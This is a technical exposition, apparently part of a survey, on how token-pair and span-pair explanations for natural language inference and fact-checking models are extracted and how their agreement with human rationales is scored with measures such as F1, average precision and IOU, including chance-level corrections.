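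Ye and colleagues found that raising the attention weights in every layer at once can distort the gradients, because the weights in a higher layer normally depend on the layers below. Their layer-wise version changes one layer at a time and lets the model compute the others as usual. The score for the pair is the sum of the results over all heads and layers.

They illustrate the benefit of pairs with a yes/no question whose answer depended on whether two films were both documentaries. Two token-level methods gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", suggesting that the model had compared them. But the model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced either or both with "romance". The layer-wise pair scores gave little weight to "documentary", which looked less sensible but fitted the model's behaviour better. Pair scores also did better overall in their tests, but the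 tests used question answering rather than SNLI or FEVER.

### From token pairs to span pairs

Ray Choudhury and colleagues group tokens by their pair scores and build spans from the groups, because there are too many possible span pairs to score one by one.

#### Building the graph

The first step is to build a graph in which each token is a node and each link joins a token in one text to a token in the other. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use attention weights from the top layer as link strengths, but note that any token-pair scores would work. Sun and colleagues build separate graphs from Bivariate Shapley, attention and layer-wise attention attribution.

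The table shows invented link strengths for the running example, with the premise in the rows and the hypothesis in the columns. For simplicity, the strengths are whole numbers and are the same in both directions.

| | Two | men | are | walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **women** | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| **are** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **running** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

A token-pair explanation would simply rank these numbers, with "women" and "men" at the top, followed by "running" and "walking".

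#### Choosing the attention head

Each attention head's weights would produce a different graph. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried two ways of finding the most important head rather than averaging the heads, because different heads can capture different relations.

Both methods of choosing a head divide the marker's final representation into equal blocks, one per head (12 blocks of 64 numbers in BERT-base). The "Classifier Weight" method adds up the classifier's weights on each block for the predicted label, reversing the sign of any weight applied to a negative number, and chooses the head whose block has the highest total. The "Scalar Mix" method trains a new classifier on a weighted mixture of the blocks, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and chooses the head whose block has the largest weight in the mixture.

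The blocks probably do not correspond to heads. In the architecture Hao and colleagues describe, the model multiplies the combined output of the heads by another matrix, which mixes them together, so any block of the final representation can contain information from every head. Neither method establishes that the chosen head contributed most to the prediction.

#### Finding communities

The next step is to divide the graph into communities, groups of tokens with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, designed for networks with millions of nodes. The algorithm searches for a division with high modularity:

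Q = (1 / 2m) Σ [ A(i, j) − k(i) k(j) / 2m ]

The sum covers all pairs of tokens in the same community, counted in both directions. A(i, j) is now the strength of the link between two tokens, k(i) is the total strength of token i's links, and m is the total link strength in the whole graph. The second term is the link strength expected by chance, given how strongly each token is linked overall. Modularity is high when links inside communities are stronger than chance would predict. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use a version for graphs whose links have a direction, which gives the same result here because the invented scores are symmetric.

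In the example, m is 42. "Women" and "men" each have links totalling 14, so the expected strength between them is 14 × 14 / 84, or about 2.3. The actual strength is 8, which is a good reason to group them. For "women" and "walking", the expected and actual strengths are both 2, so their link is no reason to group them.

The algorithm starts with every token in its own community. It moves each token to the neighbouring community that raises modularity most, and stops when no single move raises it further. Here it produces four pairs: "Two" with "Two", "women" with "men", "are" with "are", and "running" with "walking". This partition has a modularity of 0.259.

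Louvain then treats each of these communities as a single node and repeats the process. The community of "Two" and "Two" merges with that of "women" and "men", and the community of "are" and "are" merges with that of "running" and "walking". Modularity rises to 0.308, and no further merger improves it.

This procedure is fast but does not guarantee the best division. The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm considers the tokens, though Blondel and colleagues found little effect on modularity in early tests. Maximising modularity can also merge small communities that should stay separate. In an artificial network of 30 tightly linked groups arranged in a ring, the algorithm found all 30 in its first pass and then merged them into pairs.

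#### Joining tokens into spans

Within each community, neighbouring tokens from the same text form a span. In the example, one community gives "Two women" and "Two men", and the other gives "are running" and "are walking". These are the high-level pairs from SpanEx.

A community can contain tokens that are not adjacent. If "women" and "running" were in the same community without "are", they would form two separate spans. Ray Choudhury and colleagues then pair every span from one text with every span from the other. Sun and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which each community produces one span pair.

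### Scoring the span pairs

In the final step, Ray Choudhury and colleagues score each span pair by adding up the strengths of all the links between the two spans, then rank the pairs. The pair "Two women" and "Two men" scores 4 + 3 + 3 + 8 = 18, and the pair "are running" and "are walking" scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 7 = 16.

Sun and colleagues say they average the token-pair scores, but their formula divides the sum by the number of tokens in the two spans, not by the number of token pairs. Both methods give 4.5 and 4 for the span pairs above because two spans of two tokens contain four tokens and form four token pairs.

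The results differ for other lengths. The next table is based on the assumption that every link has a strength of 1.

| Length of the two spans | Token pairs | Tokens | Sum of links | Sum divided by tokens | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

The 2023 rule scores the pair of three-token spans nine times as high as the pair of single tokens, and the formula printed by Sun and colleagues scores it three times as high. Only a true average would give the two pairs equal scores. If Sun and colleagues' code follows their formula, their rankings favour long spans, though less than the original method's do.

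A preference for long spans is sometimes justified, because a phrase pair with many contributing links has a larger total contribution, which a sum reflects. A true average over links has the opposite drawback, since adding any link weaker than the current average lowers the score. In the running example, the true average is 8 for "women" with "men" and 4.5 for "Two women" with "Two men". Dividing by tokens instead puts the longer pair ahead, by 4.5 to 4. The scoring rule can therefore determine whether an explanation favours words or phrases, even when the model and its token-pair scores are the same.

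### Where extraction breaks

#### Cut phrases

Ray Choudhury and colleagues warn that a span may begin or end in the middle of a phrase. In one of their examples, the premise is "A couple walk hand in hand down a street" and the hypothesis is "A couple is walking together". The top-ranked pair was "hand" with "together". They mark it as wrong because the words are unrelated, but the full phrase "hand in hand" implies being together.

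The graph makes such cuts likely because it has no information about word order or grammar. "Two" and "women" end up in the same span only if both have strong links to the same words in the other text. The modularity formula also makes it slightly harder to keep phrases together. It is based on an expected link between any two tokens, but the graph never links tokens from the same text, so putting two of them in one community always adds a penalty.

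#### Words without a counterpart

Some words have no match in the other text, but the algorithm will usually give them one anyway. Modularity measures a token's links relative to their total strength, so even very weak links can place the token in a community. In another published example, the hypothesis is "A man watches his daughter leap" and nobody in the premise is watching anything, but the top-ranked pair is "while" and "watches".

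#### No relation type and no levels

An extracted span pair has a score but no relation type, unlike the annotators' links in SpanEx. A reader can tell that "Two women" and "Two men" exclude each other, but the explanation does not show whether the model linked them for that reason or because both contain "Two".

The method also does not produce separate high-level and low-level pairs, although the annotators did. Each token belongs to only one community in the final division, so the method cannot output both "women" paired with "men" and "Two women" paired with "Two men". In the running example, Louvain's first pass found the low-level pairs and its second pass found the high-level ones. Blondel and colleagues suggest that such intermediate divisions can be meaningful. Keeping them might help here, but they might not match the annotators' levels on real inputs.

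#### Dependence on the token-pair scores

Louvain forms spans from the token-pair scores without using the model, so if the scores are misleading, the spans will be too, however sensible they look. With attention scores, the problems of the chosen head and the top layer affect every span pair. Bivariate Shapley and layer-wise attention attribution avoid those problems, but their scores can be negative, and modularity assumes non-negative links. Researchers therefore have to drop, shift or otherwise change the negative scores before building the graph, and each choice could produce different spans.

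## Scoring tokens

Researchers can score token-level agreement for a fixed selection of tokens or for a ranking of all tokens. In the running example, suppose the gold tokens are "women", "running", "men" and "walking", and an explanation method ranks "women" first, followed by "are" (from the premise), "running", "men", "walking" and the other three tokens.

### Scores for a fixed selection

Precision is the share of selected tokens that are gold, and recall is the share of gold tokens that the selection includes. F1 combines them into one number that is high only if both are high. If E is the set of selected tokens and G the set of gold tokens, the formulas are:

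precision = |E ∩ G| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ G| / |G|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores depend on how much of the ranking counts as the explanation.

| Selection | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Top 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| All 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Selecting the whole input gives an F1 of 0.67, twice the score for selecting only the top two tokens, although it explains nothing. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for selecting everything.

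Researchers also have to decide how many of the top-ranked tokens to select. DeYoung and colleagues, when their faithfulness tests need a fixed selection, take as many tokens as the average human rationale in the dataset contains. For e-SNLI this would be about five, since Atanasova and colleagues count an average of 5.3 marked tokens out of 27.4 per test pair. Selecting the same number for every input limits the score on many of them. If a pair has only two gold tokens, even a selection of five that includes both has a precision of only 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57.

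The F1 score also depends on how it is averaged across inputs. The software library ferret, which evaluates explanations, offers two versions. The macro average is the mean of the F1 scores for individual inputs, while the micro average is a single F1 score calculated from the pooled token counts of all inputs. Suppose a method selects exactly the two gold tokens in a short input. In a long input with 20 gold tokens, it selects 20 tokens, of which five are gold. The macro average is 0.63 and the micro average is 0.32.

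### Scores for a ranking

Average precision (AP) avoids the choice of a cut-off by using every possible one:

AP = Σ [recall(k) − recall(k − 1)] × precision(k)

Here precision(k) and recall(k) are the scores for the top k tokens, and the sum runs over all ranks. Recall rises by the same amount at each gold token and does not change at other tokens, so AP is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the gold tokens.

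In the example, the gold tokens are at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 5. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and the average is 0.80. The three tokens at the bottom do not affect the result.

AP penalizes early mistakes most. If "are" ranked fifth, below all the gold tokens, AP would be 1. It would fall to 0.95 if "are" ranked fourth and to 0.68 if it ranked first. AP depends only on the order of the tokens, so it is the same whether "women" scores slightly higher than "are" or a hundred times higher.

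Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all inputs in a dataset. Atanasova et al. and Sun et al. use it to measure agreement with human rationales.

DeYoung and colleagues instead use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the selection grows from the top token to the whole input. AP is one way to calculate this area. Another is to join the points with straight lines, but this can give a result that is too optimistic, according to the documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a common function for calculating AP. Straight lines can also give a result lower than AP, as in the running example, where they give 0.77 if the curve starts at a precision of 1, compared with an AP of 0.80.

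Token F1 and AUPRC remain in use as measures of plausibility, for example in *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing explanation methods.

### The chance level

A random ranking puts some gold tokens near the top by luck. For an input of n tokens, of which R are gold, its expected AP is:

H/n + ((R − 1)/(n − 1)) × (1 − H/n), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

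The formula follows from considering a single gold token, which is equally likely to be at any rank. Suppose it is at rank i. It counts as one gold token itself, and each of the i − 1 tokens above it is gold with probability (R − 1)/(n − 1). The expected precision at that rank is therefore:

[1 + (i − 1)(R − 1)/(n − 1)] / i

Averaging this over all n ranks gives the formula. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove a version that also covers rankings cut off after k items.

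In the running example, n is 8, R is 4 and H is about 2.72, so the chance level is 0.62, which makes the ranking's AP of 0.80 less impressive. A random ranking can place the four gold tokens in 70 equally likely ways, and 11 of these score at least as high, so it would do as well about one time in six. Chance has much less effect on an average over thousands of inputs. When Atanasova and colleagues repeated their random baseline on e-SNLI, its MAP had a standard deviation of only 0.001.

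Researchers have often assumed that the chance level of average precision equals the share of gold items. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, showed that it is higher, especially for short lists. With two gold items out of five, it is 0.593 rather than 0.40. The difference falls below 0.01 for lists of at least 600 items, but SNLI inputs are far shorter.

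The chance level also depends on which tokens count as gold. If the gold tokens come from SpanEx's high-level pairs, all eight tokens are gold and every ranking scores 1, including a random one. Such an input cannot distinguish between explanations, but it still raises the dataset's average score.

A simple correction is to calculate how much of the possible improvement over chance an explanation achieves:

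(score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The corrected score has the same form as the kappa score for annotators. It is 0.48 for the ranking in the example and undefined when every token is gold. When only dataset averages are available, the corrected score is approximate, because the averages combine inputs with different chance levels.

### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

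Random explanations score very differently from paper to paper, even on the same dataset. The table below shows scores for random rankings of single tokens. Sun and colleagues reported percentages, converted here to a 0-to-1 scale, and their ranges cover separate experiments with BERT and BART.

| Paper | Dataset | Gold tokens | Measure | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | e-SNLI | Highlighted words | AUPRC | 0.357 |
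| Atanasova and colleagues | e-SNLI | Highlighted words | MAP | 0.297 |
| Sun and colleagues | SNLI | Words in linked pairs | MAP | 0.73–0.76 |
| DeYoung and colleagues | FEVER | Whole evidence sentences | AUPRC | 0.244 |
| Sun and colleagues | FEVER | Words in linked pairs | MAP | 0.61–0.63 |

A score of 0.60 would be far above chance on e-SNLI in Atanasova and colleagues' study but well below chance on SNLI in Sun and colleagues'. The chance levels differ because of the share of gold tokens, the length of the texts and the scoring procedure.

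#### Gold coverage and text length

The formula shows how the first two of these affect the chance level.

| Tokens in the input | 20% gold | 50% gold | 70% gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 330 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The gold share affects the chance level much more than input length does. For a 30-token input, raising the gold share from 20% to 70% increases the chance level by 0.45. Making the input eleven times longer while keeping the gold share at 20% lowers it by only 0.07.

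These two factors explain most of the variation between the papers. For an e-SNLI pair of average length in Atanasova and colleagues' data, with 19% of its tokens marked, the formula gives 0.28, close to their random score of 0.297. Variation in length may explain the small difference, since short inputs raise the average chance level more than long ones lower it.

DeYoung and colleagues report a higher gold share for e-SNLI, about 26% of each relevant text, and they store the premise and hypothesis as separate texts averaging 16 tokens. The formula gives 0.37 if the score covers one 16-token text with four gold tokens, and 0.34 if it covers a whole pair of 27 tokens with seven gold. Their random score of 0.357 lies between the two.

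DeYoung and colleagues' inputs for FEVER are much longer, averaging 327 tokens, of which 20% to 22% are gold. The formula gives 0.21 to 0.23, a little below the reported 0.244. A method has to find the evidence sentences in a Wikipedia text to score well. In Sun and colleagues' study, which uses SpanEx, a method only has to find the linked words in the claim and one evidence sentence. The two FEVER scores therefore measure success at different tasks.

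Sun and colleagues' random scores imply that a much larger share of the tokens is gold. A full random ranking of a 27-token SNLI pair would score between 0.74 and 0.77 only if 19 or 20 of the tokens were gold. The e-SNLI highlights are much too sparse for this, so the gold tokens must come mainly from SpanEx.

#### Procedure

Sun and colleagues also shorten the rankings. A list of span pairs contains more tokens than an equally long list of single tokens, so they limit each form of explanation to the same number of distinct tokens, set by the top span pairs. This makes the comparison fairer but changes the chance level. In the running example, cutting a random ranking after four tokens lowers its expected AP from 0.62 to 0.36, because gold tokens below the cut add nothing to the score.

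The result also depends on the divisor. Manzhos and colleagues divide the total by the number of gold items or the length of the shortened list, whichever is smaller. With a cut after two tokens, this gives a chance level of 0.43 in the running example, while dividing by all four gold tokens gives 0.21.

Sun and colleagues' printed formula divides by the total number of gold tokens. Under that rule, the average score of a random list cannot exceed the share of the text it contains. Their highest random score for single tokens is 0.76, so either the lists contained at least three quarters of the text on average or the code used a different divisor. A list that long would be of little use for identifying which words mattered most.

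The chance level can even vary between forms of explanation in the same experiment. On FEVER, random single tokens scored 0.61 to 0.63, while random span pairs scored 0.68 to 0.70. The pairs probably scored higher because each one takes words from both the claim and the evidence. Random pairs therefore draw heavily on the claim, which is usually shorter and probably has a larger share of linked words, so a span-pair explanation needs a baseline of random span pairs even when the score ignores the pairing.

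Correcting for chance can reverse the order of two results. For BERT on SNLI, the best single-token score is 0.776 in Sun and colleagues' study and 0.624 in Atanasova and colleagues'. However, the first is only 5% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while the second is 47%. Even with this correction, the studies are not equivalent, because they give credit for different words.

### Early results

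Several studies tested single-token explanations on e-SNLI and FEVER before researchers compared tokens with pairs and spans. The table shows how well rankings from the models in DeYoung et al. and Atanasova et al. agreed with the human rationales.

| Method | e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues | FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues | e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.297 |
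| Attention | 0.395 | 0.235 | – |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.232 | 0.615 |
| Gradient × input | – | – | 0.624 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.291 | 0.465 |
| Shapley sampling | – | – | 0.511 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 0.537 |

LIME removes words from the input in many combinations and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Occlusion replaces one token at a time and measures the change in the prediction. "Gradient × input" multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding.

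LIME's two scores on e-SNLI are both 24% of the way from chance to a perfect score, although the raw values differ. The gradient results agree much less closely. LIME did better than gradients in DeYoung and colleagues' study and worse in Atanasova and colleagues', so neither method is reliably closer to human rationales. One possible reason is that DeYoung and colleagues added an LSTM network on top of BERT, while Atanasova and colleagues used BERT with a simple classifier.

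For BERT, a gradient method produces 768 values per token, which researchers have to combine into one score. Atanasova and colleagues tried averaging them and taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). For gradient × input, the norm gave 0.624 and the average 0.356, with the same model and gradients. They suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. For plain gradients, the two options gave almost identical scores.

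On FEVER, attention and gradients scored slightly below random. This may be because the gold annotations are whole sentences, and a method that picks out a few important words will rank the rest of the sentence near the bottom.

In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, LIME scores highest for agreement with human rationales on e-SNLI and FEVER. Attention scores higher than LIME and gradients on most of the other datasets, and DeYoung and colleagues conclude that it agrees better with human rationales than those two methods do.

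They also tested models that first select part of the text and then predict the label from that part alone. On e-SNLI, one such model had a token F1 of 0.379 when it learned only from labels and 0.692 when it also learned from human rationales. On FEVER, the same design scored zero without human rationales and 0.234 with them, below the roughly 0.33 for selecting the whole text. A different model, which learned to select whole sentences, reached 0.812, but it had an advantage because the gold annotation also marks whole sentences.

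### High scores without a good explanation

In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne et al. (2019) scored token explanations on e-SNLI separately for the premise and the hypothesis. They counted a word as gold if any annotator had highlighted it, which made 18.5% of premise words and 35.2% of hypothesis words gold. The first row of the table is calculated from these percentages.

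| Selection method | F1, premise | F1, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Every word | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Attention above a threshold | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The same, with added training penalties | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Anchors | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Model trained on the highlights | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Anchors looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change. In the premise, only LIME and the model trained on the highlights did better than selecting every word. In both the premise and the hypothesis, attention did worse than selecting every word. But LIME was much slower than attention, taking 64 seconds per pair compared with 0.01 seconds.

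The training penalties were meant to make the model's attention resemble human highlighting. One penalty discouraged attention to the premise when the label was neutral, following e-SNLI's rule that annotators highlight only the hypothesis in those cases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying the annotation rules rather than from better explanations.

The model trained on the highlights had the highest F1 in both sentences. However, Thorne and colleagues found that it tended to select words that people often highlight, such as "man", "woman", "dog" and "people", and often missed the words that explained the particular pair. Most of the words it commonly selected do not appear in published lists of words that strongly predict the label. A method can evidently score well by learning which words annotators tend to mark, without identifying why a given pair has its label.

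Knowing only which sentence each token comes from is enough to improve a ranking's score. Suppose a pair has 16 premise tokens, three of them gold, and 10 hypothesis tokens, four of them gold, shares close to those in Thorne and colleagues' data. A fully random ranking has an expected AP of 0.35. Putting all the hypothesis tokens first, in random order, raises it to 0.45 without any information about the model or the meaning of the words.

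Something similar may explain a result from Atanasova and colleagues, who also computed explanations for untrained networks with random weights. Untrained BERT's explanations scored no better than random rankings, with a MAP between 0.25 and 0.29. For an LSTM, which processes the words in sequence, gradient explanations scored 0.411 before training and 0.502 after it, compared with 0.297 for a random ranking. More than half of the LSTM's advantage over random was therefore present before training. An untrained network can still be more sensitive to some positions in the input than others, and the gold words are not evenly distributed. A random ranking is thus too weak a baseline to show that agreement comes from what a model has learned, and scores from an untrained copy of the same model are a stricter baseline.

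## Scoring spans and pairs of spans

Two measures are called "span-level". IOU F1 compares single spans and counts a predicted span as a match if it overlaps a gold span enough, while interaction-level agreement compares linked pairs of spans.

### Overlap between single spans

IOU stands for "intersection over union". DeYoung and colleagues borrowed it from computer vision. For a predicted span P and a gold span G, it is the number of tokens in both spans divided by the number in at least one of them:

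IOU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

A predicted span matches a gold span if their IOU is more than 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted spans that match a gold span, recall is the share of gold spans that match a predicted span, and F1 combines the two as before. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too harsh because one extra token breaks the match but usually doesn't change the meaning.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Two women are running to catch a bus" and the gold span is "to catch a bus". The table shows four possible selections.

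| Selected text | IOU with the gold span | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "catch a bus" | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "to catch" and "bus" | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.86 |
| "running to catch a bus" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| The whole sentence | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |

The first two selections each contain three of the four gold tokens, so their token F1 is the same. But leaving out "a" splits the second selection into two spans, and neither matches the gold span. "To catch" covers exactly half of the gold span, and the rule requires more than half. Token explanations are prone to this problem because they score each token separately, and a word like "a" may well score lower than its neighbours.

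Selecting the whole sentence gets no credit here, which is an advantage over token F1. A disadvantage is that every span that meets the threshold gets the same score, so "running to catch a bus" scores 1, just like the exact gold span.

The threshold is also much stricter for short spans than for long ones. If the gold span is one word, a two-word prediction that contains it has an IOU of 0.5, which is too low, so only an exact match counts. If the gold span is two words, a prediction can include one extra word but cannot omit one. Highlights in e-SNLI are usually only one or two words long, so IOU F1 on that dataset is close to the exact matching that DeYoung and colleagues wanted to avoid. Because the spans are so short, a program that accepts an IOU of exactly 0.5 could also give noticeably higher scores than one that follows the printed definition.

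### IOU F1 on e-SNLI and FEVER

DeYoung and colleagues also report IOU F1 for the select-then-predict models from the previous section. One of these, by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), trains the selector and predictor together, while the two pipelines train them separately, with the selector trained on human rationales.

| Model | Learned from human rationales | e-SNLI, IOU F1 | e-SNLI, token F1 | FEVER, IOU F1 | FEVER, token F1 |
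|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | No | 0.261 | 0.379 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | Yes | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.218 | 0.234 |
| Pipeline without BERT | Yes | – | – | 0.540 | 0.523 |
| Pipeline with BERT | Yes | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.835 | 0.812 |

On e-SNLI, the model trained only on labels has a much lower IOU F1 than token F1. It found some of the highlighted words but often got the boundaries of the highlights wrong. It may have selected scattered words, or it may have selected too much text, since its training penalized gaps between selected words. The two measures are almost equal for the models trained on human rationales, which gave them examples of how short the highlights usually are.

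The gap can be far larger when the gold spans are longer. In a dataset of film reviews, the marked passages average about seven or eight tokens. On this dataset, the version of Lei and colleagues' design trained only on labels selected many of the marked words but matched almost none of the marked passages, with a token F1 of 0.322 and an IOU F1 of 0.012.

On FEVER, the two scores are close for a different reason. The gold spans and the pipelines' selections are all whole sentences, so a selected sentence either matches a gold sentence exactly or doesn't overlap one at all. The 0.5 threshold therefore hardly matters, and IOU F1 does little more than count correct sentences.

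An explanation made up of important words would score badly on the same data. Ten neighbouring words from a gold sentence of 31 tokens, about the average length, would have an IOU of 0.32, an IOU F1 of zero and a token F1 of 0.49.

#### Counting sentences instead

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, counted sentences directly so that sentence length would not affect the score. Their model pairs the claim with each sentence of the document, predicts a label from each pair and keeps the most confident prediction. The sentence used for that prediction is the rationale. One version can also select two sentences.

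Glockner and colleagues also changed what counts as complete evidence. For the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages, one gold sentence says that she married four times, and another describes how her first three marriages and her last one ended. Either sentence is enough to support the claim. They therefore compare the selected evidence with only the most similar gold rationale, so a model that finds one of these sentences gets full credit. If the score required both sentences, recall would be 0.5.

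The table compares their sentence scores with IOU F1 and token F1 for the same models on FEVER, all on a scale of 0 to 100. "Supervised" models learned from human rationales.

| Model | Sentence F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues' pipeline with BERT, supervised | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 |
| One sentence, unsupervised | 79.7 | 75.6 | 73.7 |
| One sentence, supervised | 91.9 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
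| Up to two sentences, unsupervised | 83.8 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| Up to two sentences, supervised | 91.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 |

On FEVER, all three measures rank these models in the same order. Sentence F1 is four to five points higher than IOU F1 in every row, probably because it does not penalize a model for leaving out alternative evidence.

Glockner and colleagues also counted how often a model both predicted the right label and selected all the sentences of a gold rationale. The unsupervised one-sentence model labelled 90.1% of claims correctly but met both conditions for only 72.2%. The supervised version labelled 90.7% correctly and met both conditions for 83.9%.

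### Hard and soft measures

*Disagreeing Rationales* calls IOU F1 and token F1 "hard" measures and rank-based measures such as AUPRC "soft". Hard measures treat all selected tokens as equally important.

The same explanation can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. In the bus example, suppose a method ranks "to", "catch" and "bus" first, then "a", then the other words. This ranking has an AP of 1 because the four gold tokens come first. But if the explanation consists of the top three tokens, its IOU F1 is zero.

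Differences of this size also occur in practice. *Disagreeing Rationales* includes two versions of a hate speech classifier, one trained on the words that most annotators highlighted and the other on the words that at least one annotator highlighted.

| Training rationales | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words most annotators highlighted | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| Words any annotator highlighted | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |

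The second version scores much higher on IOU F1 and the first much higher on AUPRC, while their token F1 scores are nearly equal. The first version may have ranked the words well but selected them in fragments. The second may have selected reasonable passages but ranked the words badly, which would not lower its F1 because ranking within a selection has no effect on that score. The researchers used a single random seed, so the exact differences could change in another run, but a comparison based on only one of these measures would clearly be unreliable.

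### Agreement on pairs

Interaction-level agreement is the AP of a ranking of pairs. In the running example, suppose the gold pairs are ("women", "men") and ("running", "walking"), and a method produces the following ranking.

| Rank | Pair | Gold pair | Precision so far | New gold tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "women" with "walking" | No | 0 | "women", "walking" |
| 2 | "running" with "men" | No | 0 | "running", "men" |
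| 3 | "women" with "men" | Yes | 1/3 | None |
| 4 | "running" with "walking" | Yes | 2/4 | None |

The gold pairs are at ranks 3 and 4, so the interaction-level AP is (1/3 + 2/4) / 2, or about 0.42. The token-level AP is 1, because the first two pairs contain all four gold tokens and no others.

Chance levels are lower for pairs than for tokens because a smaller share of possible pairs is gold. Here two of the 16 possible pairs are gold, and a random ranking of all 16 has an expected AP of 0.26. The ranking in the table is therefore better than chance, even though its top two pairs are both wrong.

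This result comes entirely from finding the right words. Randomly ranking the four possible pairs of gold words gives an expected AP of 0.68, and the method's 0.42 is the lowest score any ranking of those four pairs can get. Comparing a method with a random baseline drawn from all pairs gives it credit for both finding the words and linking them, so testing the links alone would require a baseline that keeps an explanation's words and shuffles how they are paired.

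To calculate token-level agreement for pairs, Sun and colleagues split each pair into tokens and add them all to the list at once. Suppose the top pair is "women" with "are", and only "women" is in the human rationale. Precision is then 1/2 when "women" enters the list, whereas it would be 1 for a token explanation that ranked "women" first and "are" second. For span pairs, the order of the words inside a span has no effect.

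### Rules for matching pairs

The example above is simple because each gold pair consists of two single words and there is only one set of gold pairs. SpanEx has longer phrases, two levels of links and three annotators, so researchers must make several more choices before calculating a score.

#### Exact or partial matches

The next table compares three possible rules when the gold pair is "Two women" with "Two men".

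| Predicted pair | Same words in both spans | IOU above 0.5 in both texts | A shared token in both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two women" with "Two men" | Match | Match | Match |
| "Two women are" with "Two men are" | No match | Match | Match |
| "women" with "men" | No match | No match | Match |
| "Two" with "Two" | No match | No match | Match |
| The whole premise with the whole hypothesis | No match | No match | Match |

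The first rule rejects the pair "women" and "men", although these are exactly the words that conflict. The IOU rule also rejects this pair, because each word covers only half of its gold span, but it accepts the longer pair that includes "are".

Ray Choudhury and colleagues used the last rule for relaxed matching between annotators. It works less well for scoring explanations, because it accepts "Two" with "Two", a pair that has nothing to do with the contradiction. It also accepts the pair of whole sentences as a match for every gold pair, although pairing whole sentences explains nothing.

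Partial matching also causes a problem when several predictions match the same gold pair. Under the last rule, the predicted pairs "women" with "men" and "Two" with "Two" both match the gold pair "Two women" with "Two men". If both count as correct, a method can improve its score by listing fragments of the same phrase. If only the first counts, the second is treated as a mistake and lowers the precision of any correct pair ranked below it.

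#### High-level or low-level links

The level of the gold links can determine which form of explanation scores higher. In the running example, a token-pair explanation might rank the pairs "women"/"men" and "running"/"walking" highest, matching the low-level links. A span-pair explanation might rank "Two women"/"Two men" and "are running"/"are walking" highest, matching the high-level links. With exact matching, their AP scores would be as follows.

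| Gold links | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level only | 1 | 0 |
| High-level only | 0 | 1 |
| Both levels | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both explanations identify the same two conflicts, so the differences come entirely from the gold links. The mismatch would be common in SpanEx because a token-pair explanation can almost never exactly reproduce a link between two high-level phrases.

#### One annotator or several

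Suppose one annotator links only "women" with "men", a second links only "running" with "walking", and a third links both. An explanation ranks "running" with "walking" first and "women" with "men" second. If researchers merge the three sets of links, the explanation's AP is 1. If they score it against each annotator separately, the scores are 0.5, 1 and 1, which average 0.83. If they keep only the links that all three annotators marked, no gold pairs remain and the score is undefined.

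Merging helps here because the annotators chose different but complete links. It can hurt when they chose the same link with slightly different boundaries, for instance with and without "are". With exact matching, these count as two pairs in the merged gold annotation, and a method that puts each token in only one span can find at most one of them.

The effect on SpanEx would be substantial. Based on Ray Choudhury and colleagues' counts, each annotator marked about two high-level pairs per SNLI instance, while merging the exact pairs from all three annotators gives about 3.4.

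#### Phrases without a partner

A list of span pairs cannot include danglers, which are phrases with no counterpart in the other sentence. If the premise is "Two women are running" and the hypothesis is "Two women are running to catch a bus", the gold links connect "Two women" and "are running" across the two sentences, but "to catch a bus" has no link.

If researchers leave the dangler out of the gold items, a span-pair explanation that finds the two links has an AP of 1 without including the phrase that makes the sentence pair neutral. If they count the dangler as a third gold item, the best possible AP falls to 2/3 because no span pair can match it.

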